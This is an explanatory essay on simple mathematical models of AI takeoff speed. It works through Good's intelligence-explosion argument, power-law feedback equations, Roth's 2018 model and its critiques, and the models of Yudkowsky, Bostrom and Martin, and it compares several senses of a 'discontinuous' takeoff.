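# Simple mathematical models of AI takeoff speed and what they show about discontinuity

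## Takeoff, feedback and three meanings of discontinuity

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness in research to far beyond it. Takeoff speed means how long that period lasts, and estimates differ enormously. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, considers this scheme close to common usage.

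Some researchers study AI takeoff speed with very small mathematical models. They represent AI progress as one or a few quantities whose growth depends on their current size, then solve for the curve over time. Depending on the assumptions, the curve grows modestly, accelerates, or reaches infinity at a finite time. Much of the debate over these models is about whether takeoff would be "discontinuous", a word people use in at least three different senses.

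### Good's argument

The feedback idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already expected an "explosion" once people set a good enough machine to work designing a better one. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it for a larger, more economical successor. The version people now quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". (He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within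 the twentieth century.)

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises leave out how much a better designer adds to the next improvement. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half the size of the one before: 1 unit, then a half, then a quarter. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good supposed, but the total improvement never exceeds 2 units. His premises also allow steady progress, if the improvements are all the same size and arrive at regular intervals, and compounding progress, if each improvement is a fixed fraction of the designer's ability.

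*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this missing number as the main issue and calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment. Yudkowsky compares it to the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below one, the chain reaction dies out. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Yudkowsky sketches an AI counterpart for each range: a "fizzle" below one, in which each round of self-improvement yields less than the last; a "combustion" just above one, which looks like ordinary economic growth; and an "explosion" well above one.

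The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return per round. The Chicago pile grew slowly because some of its neutrons were delayed. With the same multiplication factor and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Uranium atoms don't get better at splitting as the neutrons multiply, so a pile with a constant factor above one grows exponentially and no faster. But a population of AI researchers might get better at research as its capability rises, in which case the return would change too. The simplest way to model this is a single equation relating the level of capability to its rate of growth.

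### One equation and its curves

Let A stand for how capable AI is at research, in any convenient unit, and t for time. The expression dA/dt is the pace at which A is rising at a given moment. A feedback law is a rule that gives this pace as a function of the present level of A. A common choice is

dA/dt = kA^p

The rate at which A grows at any moment is its current level raised to the power p, multiplied by a constant k. As A rises, this rate may change too. The constant k affects only the timescale, so doubling it makes the same history take half the time. The power p, called the growth exponent, determines the shape of the growth curve.

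When p = 0, the pace of growth doesn't depend on A, so A rises in a straight line. When p is between 0 and 1, the pace increases with A, but less than in proportion. A then follows a power of time such as t², growing without limit but by a smaller percentage each year. When p = 1, the percentage is constant, as with compound interest, and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage rises with A. Growth is then hyperbolic and has a vertical asymptote, so the curve exceeds every finite level before a finite date, the blow-up date t* (derived in the next section). No value of p makes the curve level off. That requires a law with a ceiling, such as dA/dt = k(M − A), where the pace falls towards zero as A nears a maximum M.

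The table gives one curve of each unbounded kind apart from the straight line, for which the t column itself will do.

| t | t² (p = 1/2) | 2^t (p = 1) | 1/(10 − t) (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 64 | 256 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 81 | 512 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 98 | 955 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 99.8 | 1,017 | 100 |
| 9.9999 | 100 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | no value |

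The hyperbola stays below the exponential for more than 99.9% of the run. By t = 8 it has grown fivefold while 2^t has grown 256-fold, so someone who stopped watching then would probably have worried about the wrong curve.

The hyperbola catches up with the exponential because its doubling time keeps shrinking. The exponential always takes one unit of time to double, while the hyperbola takes 5 units the first time, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These infinitely many intervals add up to exactly 10 units. In his blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a rough real-world version, guessing that the world economy might at some point double in 20 years, then in 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years.

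Rising percentage growth alone doesn't guarantee an asymptote. The percentage growth rate of 2^(2^t) doubles with every unit of time, so the curve is superexponential (its percentage growth rate rises without bound). It reaches a 309-digit number at t = 10 but remains finite at every later time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a more extreme case, tetrational growth, in which A grows as a tower of exponents that gains a level at each step. That curve has no asymptote either, unless the steps shorten fast enough.

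### What people mean by "discontinuous"

A curve is continuous, roughly, if one can draw it without lifting the pen. The curve 1/(10 − t) is continuous at every moment before it blows up at t = 10. Until then its level and slope are finite and change smoothly, and the curve never switches from ordinary to explosive at any one instant. Calling a hyperbolic takeoff discontinuous because of its vertical asymptote is therefore a claim only about t = 10.

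*Modelling Continuous Progress* (Martin, 2020) reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new growth mode, which would appear as a step in AI capability or in its rate of change. A step in capability is a jump, such as from 3 to 6 with nothing in between. A step in the rate is a kink, as when capability that was rising by 1 a year starts rising by 10 a year. Models that have a kink have it because the modeller wrote one feedback law below a threshold and another above it. Martin calls hyperbolic trends "continuous, but fast", though he concedes that the label depends on one's perspective. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic pattern, yet the industrial revolution was still sudden on a scale of millennia.

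The complaint that something came out of nowhere is about forecasting. Progress breaks from trend when far more of it arrives in some period than the earlier trend predicted, whatever the curve's shape within that period. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such breaks in years of earlier progress. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and today reaches 800 with a new device. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the break is 95 years. AI Impacts counts 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and at least 100 as a large one.

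The project looked at 38 historical trends and found that 20 had at least one break, meaning a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a large break that also clearly departed from the earlier pattern. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain breaks, so these shares are closer to an upper bound than to an average. Nuclear weapons increased the energy per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings of the best chess programs had no break of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

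These counts depend heavily on which trend one extrapolates. AI Impacts found eleven moderate breaks in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's first-rate warships from 1637 to 1876 when it extrapolated a linear or exponential trend, but none when it extrapolated a hyperbola. A forecaster who already expected hyperbolic growth would not have been surprised by these ships.

Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. In a takeoff that fails this test, the world economy goes from something like normal growth to yearly doublings with hardly any stage in between. AI Impacts checked whether past doublings of output followed the same four-to-one pattern and found apparent exceptions only around the beginnings of farming, where the output figures rest on rough population estimates.

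His test and the asymptote can give opposite verdicts. Let t count years and let world output be 1/(10 − t). Output doubles between year 2 and year 6, from 1/8 to 1/4. The first one-year doubling doesn't start until year 8. So an economy that goes to infinity in year 10 has a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. (A hyperbola with p above 3 is steep enough to fail.)

An exponential can fail this test without an asymptote. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do anything people do and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, the total rose from about 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output instead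 grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling comes when it goes from 12.5 to 125. The total rose by only 12.5% in the previous four years, so this case fails the test. Anyone extrapolating world output would be badly surprised, even though AI output grew by the same percentage every year, with no jump or kink.

Kinks without a break turn up too. Land speed records went from gaining 1.8 mph a year to gaining 164 mph a year shortly after the first jet-propelled car, and AI Impacts still found no break above ten years when it compared the records with one straight line. (Splitting the records into several lines produces four modest ones.)

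A smooth takeoff may be little comfort to the people who have to live through it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but nobody would want to ski down. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects progress that looks gradual on a graph but takes about three years to go from AIs that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to AIs that can do all of them.

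### What a toy model is for

These are all toy models, which leave out nearly everything so that one can see whether a conclusion follows from the remaining assumptions. Good's inference from better designers to an explosion is invalid, as the example of halving improvements shows. It also doesn't follow that progress will be slow if it is continuous. Toy models can't determine the value of p for AI research. That requires measurement, along with an argument that the measured quantity is the right one. Yudkowsky wanted people on each side to write down their curves partly so that historical evidence could count against some of them.

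Some of these models predict that output will become infinite in finite time, which puts many readers off. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, listed this among the objections in its report on explosive economic growth. The economist Robert Solow joked about the difference between a quantity exceeding any bound eventually and doing so "before Christmas". *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) repeats the joke but defends the models. David Roodman fitted a curve of this type to the history of world output, and he reads its infinity as a sign that the model loses accuracy outside some range of conditions, because it omits a factor that was previously safe to ignore. One such factor may be delay, since real innovations take time to spread and calculus treats them as instantaneous. Roodman writes of a future economic explosion, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be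 big." Hardly anyone who works with these models expects output to become infinite.

How much the impossible ending matters depends on when the feedback law stops holding. The hyperbola in the table starts at 0.1 and has grown a thousandfold by t = 9.99, a hundredth of a unit before the predicted blow-up. If the law fails only after that, the thousandfold rise still happens. If it fails at t = 8, the model describes only a fivefold improvement over eight units of time, too gradual to be called an explosion.

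## Research that raises intelligence: Aaron Roth's model of 2018

The exponent in the law dA/dt = kA^p combines how fast an AI of a given ability does research with how much that research adds to its ability. Aaron Roth, a theoretical computer scientist who works on privacy and fairness in machine learning, separated the two in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speed*. He described himself as an interested outside observer and his model as a toy. The replies under the post show how much the model's conclusion depends on modeling choices that seem unimportant.

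In 2018 many researchers thought it premature to worry about superintelligent AI because it seemed so distant. The usual reply was that it might go on seeming distant until a chain reaction of self-improvement suddenly produced it. Roth took "chain reaction" in this argument to mean exponential growth, and asked what assumptions that requires.

### Two assumptions and their solution

Let R be the total amount of AI research done so far, which one might count in breakthroughs, and let I be the intelligence of the AI system. Roth assumes

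dR/dt = I and I = f(R)

In the equation on the left, research accumulates at a rate equal to the system's intelligence, so an AI that is twice as intelligent does twice as much research in a day. In the equation on the right, intelligence depends only on the research done so far, through some increasing function f. The model assumes that the AI does all the research and never gets more computers. One of the replies added a share of the work that only people can do.

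The only contentious part of the model is f. Roth compares one possibility to pumping water from a well, where twice the work brings up twice the water. In that case f(R) = R. If later research adds less than earlier research did, f flattens as R grows. If f is the square root, for example, the first 100 units of research bring intelligence to 10, and it takes another 300 to bring it to 20.

Combining the two equations gives dR/dt = f(R). If f(R) = R^p, this is the feedback law again, with R in place of A and k = 1. The growth exponent p now describes the returns to research, which diminish when p is below 1, stay constant when p = 1 and increase when p is above 1.

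To solve the equation, start the clock when R = 1 and move everything involving R to one side:

R^(−p) dR = dt

For any p other than 1, integrating both sides from the start to time t gives

(R^(1−p) − 1)/(1 − p) = t

and rearranging gives

R = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1−p))

Intelligence is then R^p. When p = 1, the integral is a logarithm, so R = e^t, where e is about 2.718. The table lists both quantities for several values of p, with their levels at t = 100.

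| p | Research R | Intelligence I | R at t = 100 | I at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (1 + 2t/3)^(3/2) | (1 + 2t/3)^(1/2) | 557 | 8.2 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1 + t/2 | 2,601 | 51 |
| 2/3 | (1 + t/3)³ | (1 + t/3)² | 40,471 | 1,179 |
| 1 | e^t | e^t | 44 digits | 44 digits |
| 3/2 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 1/(1 − t/2)³ | infinite at t = 2 | infinite at t = 2 |

When p is above 1, the bracket in the solution shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/(p − 1). The power outside the bracket is negative, so R goes to infinity there. This calculation assumed k = 1 and a starting level of 1. With any k and any starting level A₀, the same steps give a blow-up date of 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)). The factor kA₀^(p−1) is just dA/dt divided by A at the start, which is the present growth rate. So

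t* = 1/((p − 1) × present growth rate)

With p = 2 and growth of 10% a year, the blow-up is ten years away. Five years later, the growth rate has doubled to 20% and the formula gives five more years, which is the same date. A forecaster who trusts the law can calculate the date from p and today's growth rate, without knowing k.

### What Roth concluded

Roth plotted intelligence using a discrete version of the model, which adds I to R at each step. With linear f, intelligence doubles at every step and has over 300 digits after 1,000 steps. With logarithmic f, it has not reached 17 after a million steps, and reaching 30 would take roughly 370 billion. With the cube root, intelligence rises by less at each step. The square root gives a straight line, which Roth calls "hardly an explosion". With p = 2/3, the gains grow over time, but Roth describes even that curve as slower than a quadratic.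 The exact solution shows that it is quadratic, but shallow, growing like t²/9.

Roth's main conclusion, which he reached by solving the equation, was that intelligence grows only as a fixed power of time if p is even slightly below 1. Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which means that research on intelligence has no diminishing returns. Roth thought this unlikely and "counter to experience". He added that even exponential growth can be slow, and gave the example of a few dollars in a savings account, which nobody would rely on for retirement even though growth of 1% a year is exponential.

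In a postscript, Roth considers p above 1, where the model has a true vertical asymptote. A reader named Hadi Elzayn had told him this, using Osgood's test, which also handles functions that aren't powers. Exponential growth is therefore a "knife edge" between two much wider ranges of p.

Roth's mathematics is right, but growth that is "only a power of time" can still be very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists the curve for p = 0.999, which grows roughly as t^1000. The fact that this isn't exponential is little reassurance. The curves in Roth's plots grow modestly because their p is well below 1.

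His method also classifies curves by their long-run behavior, but f may not follow the same power throughout. Many activities have increasing returns early on and diminishing returns later. Suppose f(R) = R² until R reaches 1,000, after which intelligence stays constant. R grows from 1 to 1,000 in 0.999 units of time, and intelligence grows from 1 to a million. After that, research grows linearly, so his method would classify the whole history as linear growth, with no explosion.

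### Which curve to plot

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, worked through Roth's equations and was puzzled to get graphs that looked nothing like Roth's. He had plotted R, while Roth had plotted I. Demski then argued that R was the better choice because an AI that knows many concrete things can do many things, which makes R closer to what people mean by capabilities. In his view, I is the rate at which capabilities increase.

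With p = 1/2, intelligence grows linearly and research grows as the square of time. By t = 100 in the table, I is 51 and R is 2,601. With the cube root, Roth's curve flattens, but the curve for R in Demski's version steepens, growing as t^(3/2). R grows faster than linearly for any p above zero, and slightly faster than linearly even when f is logarithmic. Demski concluded that some sort of superlinear growth was almost inevitable in this model.

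The equations don't show which of them was right. R seems more relevant to worries about what an AI can do, while I is closer to worries about how quickly new abilities appear and whether anyone can keep pace. Demski allowed that "capabilities" is ambiguous and that the logarithm of R might be what matters in practice, and another reply objected that intelligence has no agreed scale. With p = 1/2, the logarithm of R flattens out over time, so the same history can be a straight line, an accelerating curve or a flattening one, depending on which quantity is plotted.

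The border between explosive and non-explosive cases doesn't move, as Demski also pointed out. One can see why by writing a feedback law for intelligence alone. Since I = R^p, the percentage growth rate of I is always p times that of R. Substituting for R gives

dI/dt = p × I^(2 − 1/p)

The exponent here is 0 when p = 1/2, which is why Roth got a straight line. It is 1 when p = 1 and above 1 exactly when p is above 1. So research and intelligence both reach infinity on the same date when p is above 1, and neither does otherwise. Demski's correction changes how dramatic the slower cases look but does not affect Roth's claim about the knife edge at p = 1.

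### Whether insights add or multiply

Christiano's replies weakened Roth's conclusion more. He doubted that many people who worried about AI expected only exponential growth. He wrote that they more commonly expected growth to be faster than exponential until limits such as available energy and raw materials slowed it. If so, Roth had shown that his opponents needed p to be exactly 1, when they already expected it to be above 1.

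Roth could answer that p above 1 is even harder to believe, because if constant returns are already rare, increasing returns should be rarer still. But Christiano rejected the idea that constant returns are an extreme case. In Roth's linear model, each unit of research adds one unit of intelligence, whether the system already has 10 units or 10 million. Christiano thought it more natural, and more common in practice, for each trick to improve efficiency by some percentage, such as 10%. A trick that makes a program 10% faster saves more when the program is already doing more.

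Roth quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). It begins with an AI as clever as Einstein that makes 40 AI breakthroughs a year, or about one every nine days. Each breakthrough makes the AI 10% faster. It starts on 1 January and makes its first breakthrough around 10 January, the next around 18 January and another around 25 January. By 20 March it is making one a day, and late on 29 March one a second.

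Alexander calls this feedback loop "exponential" and, in the same sentence, "blindingly fast as it approaches an asymptote". An exponential has no vertical asymptote, so one of these descriptions has to go. The first breakthrough takes 365/40 = 9.125 days. The AI is then 1.1 times as fast, so the next takes 9.125/1.1 = 8.3 days, then 7.5, and so on. Like the hyperbola's shrinking doubling times, these intervals have a finite sum:

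9.125/(1 − 1/1.1) = 9.125 × 11 ≈ 100 days

So the AI makes infinitely many breakthroughs by about 11 April. When it is making one a second, it has eleven seconds left. (Alexander's dates run a little early. They fit better if each interval is 10% shorter than the last, which gives a total of about 91 days, whereas a 10% gain in speed shortens the interval by only 9%.)

The continuous version gives the same picture. If I is the number of breakthroughs per year, then I = 40 × 1.1^R. Each breakthrough raises I by a fixed percentage, and breakthroughs arrive at rate I, so the growth rate of I is proportional to I itself:

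dI/dt = 0.095 × I²

The number 0.095 is the natural logarithm of 1.1. The curve is a hyperbola with p = 2, and its initial growth rate is 0.095 × 40, or 381% a year. It therefore blows up after 1/3.81 of a year, about 96 days. The step-by-step sum gave a slightly longer time because the AI there has to finish each breakthrough before it gets any faster.

Alexander uses "exponential" loosely elsewhere too. He calls world GDP an exponential trend, although on his figures its doubling time fell from a thousand years to about ten. Roth seems to have taken the word from him and then tested for the wrong thing. He tried powers and logarithms for f, but the example he was discussing has f(R) = 40 × 1.1^R, which outgrows every power of R.

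The AI needs about 142 breakthroughs to reach a rate of one per second, and the example assumes that the 142nd takes no more work than the first. People who expect diminishing returns would reject that assumption, even if they accept that breakthroughs multiply ability. The next table keeps Alexander's 10% gain and varies how much harder each breakthrough is to find than the one before.

| Extra work for each breakthrough, compared with the last | Time between breakthroughs | Equivalent p in Roth's model | Result |
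|---|---|---|---|
| none | shrinks by 9% each time | none (f outgrows every power) | infinite after 100 days |
| 5% | shrinks by 4.5% each time | 1.95 | infinite after 201 days |
| 10% | stays at 9.1 days | 1 | speed doubles every 66 days |
| 21% | grows by 10% each time | 1/2 | speed rises in a straight line |

The dividing line is where difficulty grows exactly as fast as ability. If each breakthrough makes the AI 10% faster and the next takes 10% more work, the two cancel and breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate. The row with 21% extra work is Roth's square root, the case he called hardly an explosion, so his p of 1/2 means that each 10% improvement takes 21% more work than the previous one. That could be true of AI research, but establishing it requires comparing the two rates. The general observation that good ideas get harder to find isn't enough, because they also get harder to find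 in the row with 5% extra work, where the AI still reaches infinity in under seven months.

Roth agreed that linear feedback was more plausible if breakthroughs produce multiplicative gains, and said he hadn't thought of this simple point. He may have conceded too little. If difficulty stays constant, multiplicative gains lead well past linear feedback to a blow-up. They produce linear feedback only if difficulty rises at exactly the matching rate.

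Christiano also offered some evidence about which case holds. The semiconductor industry's output and the research effort behind it have both grown exponentially, but the research effort has grown considerably more slowly. If, to use invented numbers, research spending doubled every ten years and chip performance every two, cumulative research would also double every ten years while performance doubled five times. Performance would then grow as the fifth power of cumulative research, and Roth's p would be 5, well above the knife edge. Christiano thought such superlinear returns were probably common across technologies, and he cited an earlier survey in which algorithms had improved at very roughly the pace of hardware. He acknowledged that most published performance curves come without data on the research behind them.

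Extending the chip example to takeoff requires one more assumption, about how much an improvement speeds up research. In Roth's model the thing that improves also does the research, and by writing dR/dt = I he assumed that doubling I doubles the pace of research. Better chips have helped people design chips, but nobody suggests that chip research runs twice as fast whenever performance doubles. The fifth power in the invented example measures only how research affects chips, so it isn't enough to determine a feedback exponent.

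### Machines that build more machines

Christiano's other objection was that Roth's AI can improve its own design but can't buy more computers, which economists would normally allow. In a typical model of economic growth, output is the product of capital, such as the number of machines, and technology, which determines how much each machine produces. People can invest output in either. In these terms, Roth had asked whether an intelligence explosion can happen with a fixed stock of capital.

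Let K be the number of machines, and let technology be R^e, where e measures the returns to research. Output is then R^e × K. Suppose society always spends one fixed share of output on new machines and another on research. R and K then grow in step, so if research starts in proportion to the number of machines it stays in proportion, and R^e is a constant times K^e. The number of machines added each year is a fixed share of output, so

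dK/dt = constant × K^(1+e)

This is the feedback law with p = 1 + e. If technology never improves, e is zero and capital grows exponentially, because machines build machines at a constant rate. If research helps at all, p is above 1 and capital reaches infinity in finite time, even with returns as poor as e = 0.1. In Roth's model, an exponent of 0.1 raises intelligence by only 65% over the first hundred units of time. He would have counted that as decisive evidence against an explosion, but the same exponent produces one if the machines can also multiply.

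If capital initially grows at 5% a year and e = 0.1, the blow-up comes after 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years. Over the first 20 years capital grows 2.87-fold, compared with 2.72-fold at a steady 5%. No economist could use the data to distinguish the two. Growth takes a century to reach 10% a year and another fifty years to reach 20%.

Christiano suggested that the need to build machines might mean a singularity takes years rather than the weeks people had talked of, without changing the qualitative conclusion much. He also expected the early phase to go faster than reinvestment alone would allow, as people moved resources into AI from less productive uses. The formula gives a wait of years only with better returns or faster initial growth. With e = 1 and a stock of machines that grows by 50% a year, the wait is two years. With e = 0.1 and 5% growth, it is two centuries, which for most practical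 purposes does change the conclusion.

The model also assumes that twice as many machines produce twice as much, with nothing else in short supply. If output rises only as K^a, with a below 1 because workers or land are scarce, the growth exponent is a + e. For example, a = 0.8 and e = 0.1 give 0.9, and the asymptote disappears. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) describes the history of growth in similar terms. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output led to more people as well as more capital and better technology, so every input could accumulate, and growth sped up. In the late nineteenth century, birth rates fell in richer countries, and extra output stopped producing extra workers. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Christiano's exponent of 1 + e thus depends on machines being able to do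 the work that people now do.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, criticises this kind of result, describing the forecasts of explosive growth by Davidson and others as a trivial consequence of knife-edge dynamics. Once AI replaces all labour in the equations, output depends only on inputs that can accumulate. An exponent slightly above 1 then gives infinity, while one slightly below 1 gives ordinary finite growth. The criticism is fair to anyone who treats the infinity as a finding, but it is much weaker against forecasts for a limited period, because exponents slightly above and slightly below 1 produce similar curves for a long time.

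The table shows how long a quantity takes to grow a millionfold under the law dA/dt = kA^p, for two initial growth rates, both continuously compounded.

| p | Starting at 5% a year | Starting at 100% a year | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40,000 years | 2,000 years | no |
| 0.9 | 596 years | 30 years | no |
| 1 | 276 years | 14 years | no |
| 1.1 | 150 years | 7.5 years | yes |
| 2 | 20 years | 1 year | yes |

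Raising p from 0.9 to 1.1, across the knife edge at p = 1, makes the millionfold rise four times as fast, while raising it from 1/2 to 0.9, which stays below the edge, makes the rise 67 times as fast. Roth's classification also ignores the initial growth rate, though in every row the rise is twenty times as fast at 100% a year as at 5%. A curve with p = 0.9 that starts at 100% a year completes the rise in 30 years and has no vertical asymptote, while a curve with p = 1.1 that starts at 5% takes 150 years, even though it reaches infinity in finite time.

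## A switch to self-improvement: Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Martin

In Roth's model, the AI does all of its own research from the start, so one feedback law covers its whole history. In reality, people did all the AI research at first. Some earlier models account for this with two laws, one for when people improve the machines and another for when the machines improve themselves. The curve may change abruptly when the second law replaces the first, so these models are worth checking for a discontinuity.

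### Chip designers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, starts from Moore's law, the trend for computer chips to double in power about every eighteen months. If s is the speed of computers, then in suitable units

s = e^t

Human engineers produce this trend, and their brains run at the same speed every year. Yudkowsky then imagines that the engineers, along with everyone else in the economy, are software running on the chips their factories make. When chips become twice as fast, the engineers think twice as fast and do two years of work in one calendar year.

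Let y be the time that has passed from the engineers' point of view. Their clock runs s times as fast as the outside world's, so dy/dt = s. Yudkowsky's main assumption is that chip progress depends on how long the engineers have worked, as measured by their own clock. While all engineers had ordinary brains, the two clocks agreed, so past data can't show which one matters. On his assumption s = e^y, which gives

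dy/dt = e^y

Moving everything involving y to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt. If y = 0 at the start, integrating gives 1 − e^(−y) = t, and so

y = −ln(1 − t) and s = 1/(1 − t)

Chip speed is a hyperbola with p = 2, and it blows up at t = 1. One unit of time here is 18 months divided by ln 2, or about 26 months. When 99% of that time has passed, the chips are 100 times as fast as at the start, but the engineers have lived through only about ten years. The last eight days contain infinitely many. (Yudkowsky describes the doublings as taking 18 months, then nine, and so on, which adds up to 36 months. The equation gives 26 because the engineers also speed up during each doubling.)

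Tim Tyler, a blog commenter, had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. To test this, Yudkowsky imagined giving the engineers much better chips, but no new knowledge, and asked how much faster they would work. He guessed that Intel's engineers, given chips from ten years in the future, might take 17 months per doubling instead of 18. Engineers who themselves ran on the chips would work 64 times as fast if they got chips six doublings ahead. Another commenter replied that nobody could design modern chips on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and admitted he was guessing. But his guess was a 6% speedup, so even a large error would leave the speedup from using better chips far below the speedup from running on them.

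The same method works if progress stalls. Suppose human engineers would have made no progress between 2020 and 2030. If the engineers moved onto chips in 2008, at human speed, their speed would have doubled eight times by the start of the stall, and they would be thinking 256 times as fast. The ten-year stall would then take about two weeks of calendar time.

Yudkowsky didn't consider the model realistic. It leaves out smarter minds, which he thought mattered more than faster ones, and the option of running more researchers instead of faster ones. The economist Robin Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it omitted what even the simplest standard growth models include.

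Yudkowsky's switch produces no jump and no kink, because the engineers running as software start at human speed. They first improve the chips at the same rate as the human engineers did, and that rate then starts to climb. If nobody moves the engineers onto chips until the chips can run them at 64 times human speed, the growth rate rises 64-fold on the day of the switch. The size of the kink depends on how much faster than humans the engineers can run by then.

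### Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* describes intelligence in general, instead of only speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes by the researcher Katja Grace, labels this equation "true by definition". The equation makes no prediction until someone specifies how the two quantities behave. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adds that Bostrom gave no units for any of the quantities in the equation.

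To get a prediction, suppose that the outside world applies a constant effort c and that intelligence I nevertheless grows exponentially, as computing speed has. Recalcitrance must then be falling as 1/I. Dividing c by 1/I gives dI/dt = cI, which is ordinary exponential growth. Once the system works on itself, its own intelligence adds to the outside effort, so

dI/dt = (c + I)I = cI + I²

To solve this, write it as dI/(I(c + I)) = dt and split the fraction into two parts that integrate to logarithms. If self-improvement starts at level I₀, the blow-up comes after a time

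t* = (1/c) × ln(1 + c/I₀)

and until then

I = c/(e^(c(t* − t)) − 1)

Near t* this is almost exactly 1/(t* − t), the same hyperbola as Yudkowsky's chip speed. Martin compares Bostrom's I with Yudkowsky's y and finds that one solution is the derivative of the other. Bostrom's I matches chip speed more closely, because s = 1/(1 − t) satisfies ds/dt = s², which is Bostrom's law without the outside help.

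The vertical asymptote depends heavily on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance stays constant, the same feedback produces only exponential growth. Benthall works out the case where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The added difficulty then cancels the added ability, and intelligence grows linearly. Roth's question about returns to research is the same question about recalcitrance. The evidence from computing is also weaker than it looks because, as Christiano pointed out to Roth, the research effort behind chips was growing too. Recalcitrance therefore fell more slowly than 1/I.

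Benthall also writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, which seems unfair. In Grace's summary, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise for better diets, drugs and eventually the internet, and calls the recalcitrance of AI algorithms hard to judge. Benthall's more interesting argument is about prediction, which he treats as an essential part of intelligence. A system can't calculate more accurately than perfectly, or faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get new data from the world. So recalcitrance becomes infinite at the limits of accuracy and speed. But this leaves open how far below those limits the first self-improving system would start. One that starts far below them could improve enormously before they matter.

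### Martin's gradual switch

In Bostrom's version, the system contributes nothing to its own improvement and then, at some threshold, contributes everything it has. Martin wanted to include Christiano's objection that AI should speed up AI research slightly, and then significantly, before it speeds it up radically. He therefore multiplied the self-improvement term by a fraction f(I), the share of its intelligence that the system can usefully apply to itself:

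dI/dt = cI + s × f(I) × I²

f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI)))

The second formula is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. It reaches one half at I_AGI, the level of intelligence that Martin equates with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He chose this shape because he assumed that self-improvement develops like most other technologies.

The constant c is the growth rate that the outside world produces by itself. The strength s determines how powerful self-improvement is once the system can fully use it. The steepness d determines how suddenly that happens: f goes from 10% to 90% while I rises by about 4.4/d. An infinite d gives Bostrom's sharp switch. (With d = 0, the formula makes f one half at every level, which is far from no self-improvement, so Martin's code sets f to zero by hand in that case.)

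The table compares a sharp switch with a gradual one, using c = 1, s = 1, a starting level of 1 and a threshold of 4. The growth rate is dI/dt divided by I.

| Level I | Growth rate, sharp switch | Time reached | Growth rate, d = 0.5 | Time reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.54 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.13 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1, then 5 | 1.39 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.49 | 8.05 | 1.02 |
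| infinite | – | 1.61 | – | 1.14 |

With the sharp switch, nothing unusual happens until I reaches 4. The growth rate then jumps from 1 to 5, though I itself does not jump, and the blow-up comes 0.22 time units later. With d = 0.5, the growth rate when I is 3 is already more than twice what the outside world's effort alone would produce, so anyone watching has some warning.

The gradual takeoff also finishes sooner, because the AI gets extra help below the threshold, where the sharp version gets none. Above the threshold, f is still less than 1, which slows the gradual version slightly, but growth is so fast by then that this hardly matters. Martin's plots show the same order, with slightly later times that are consistent with a starting level of 0.5.

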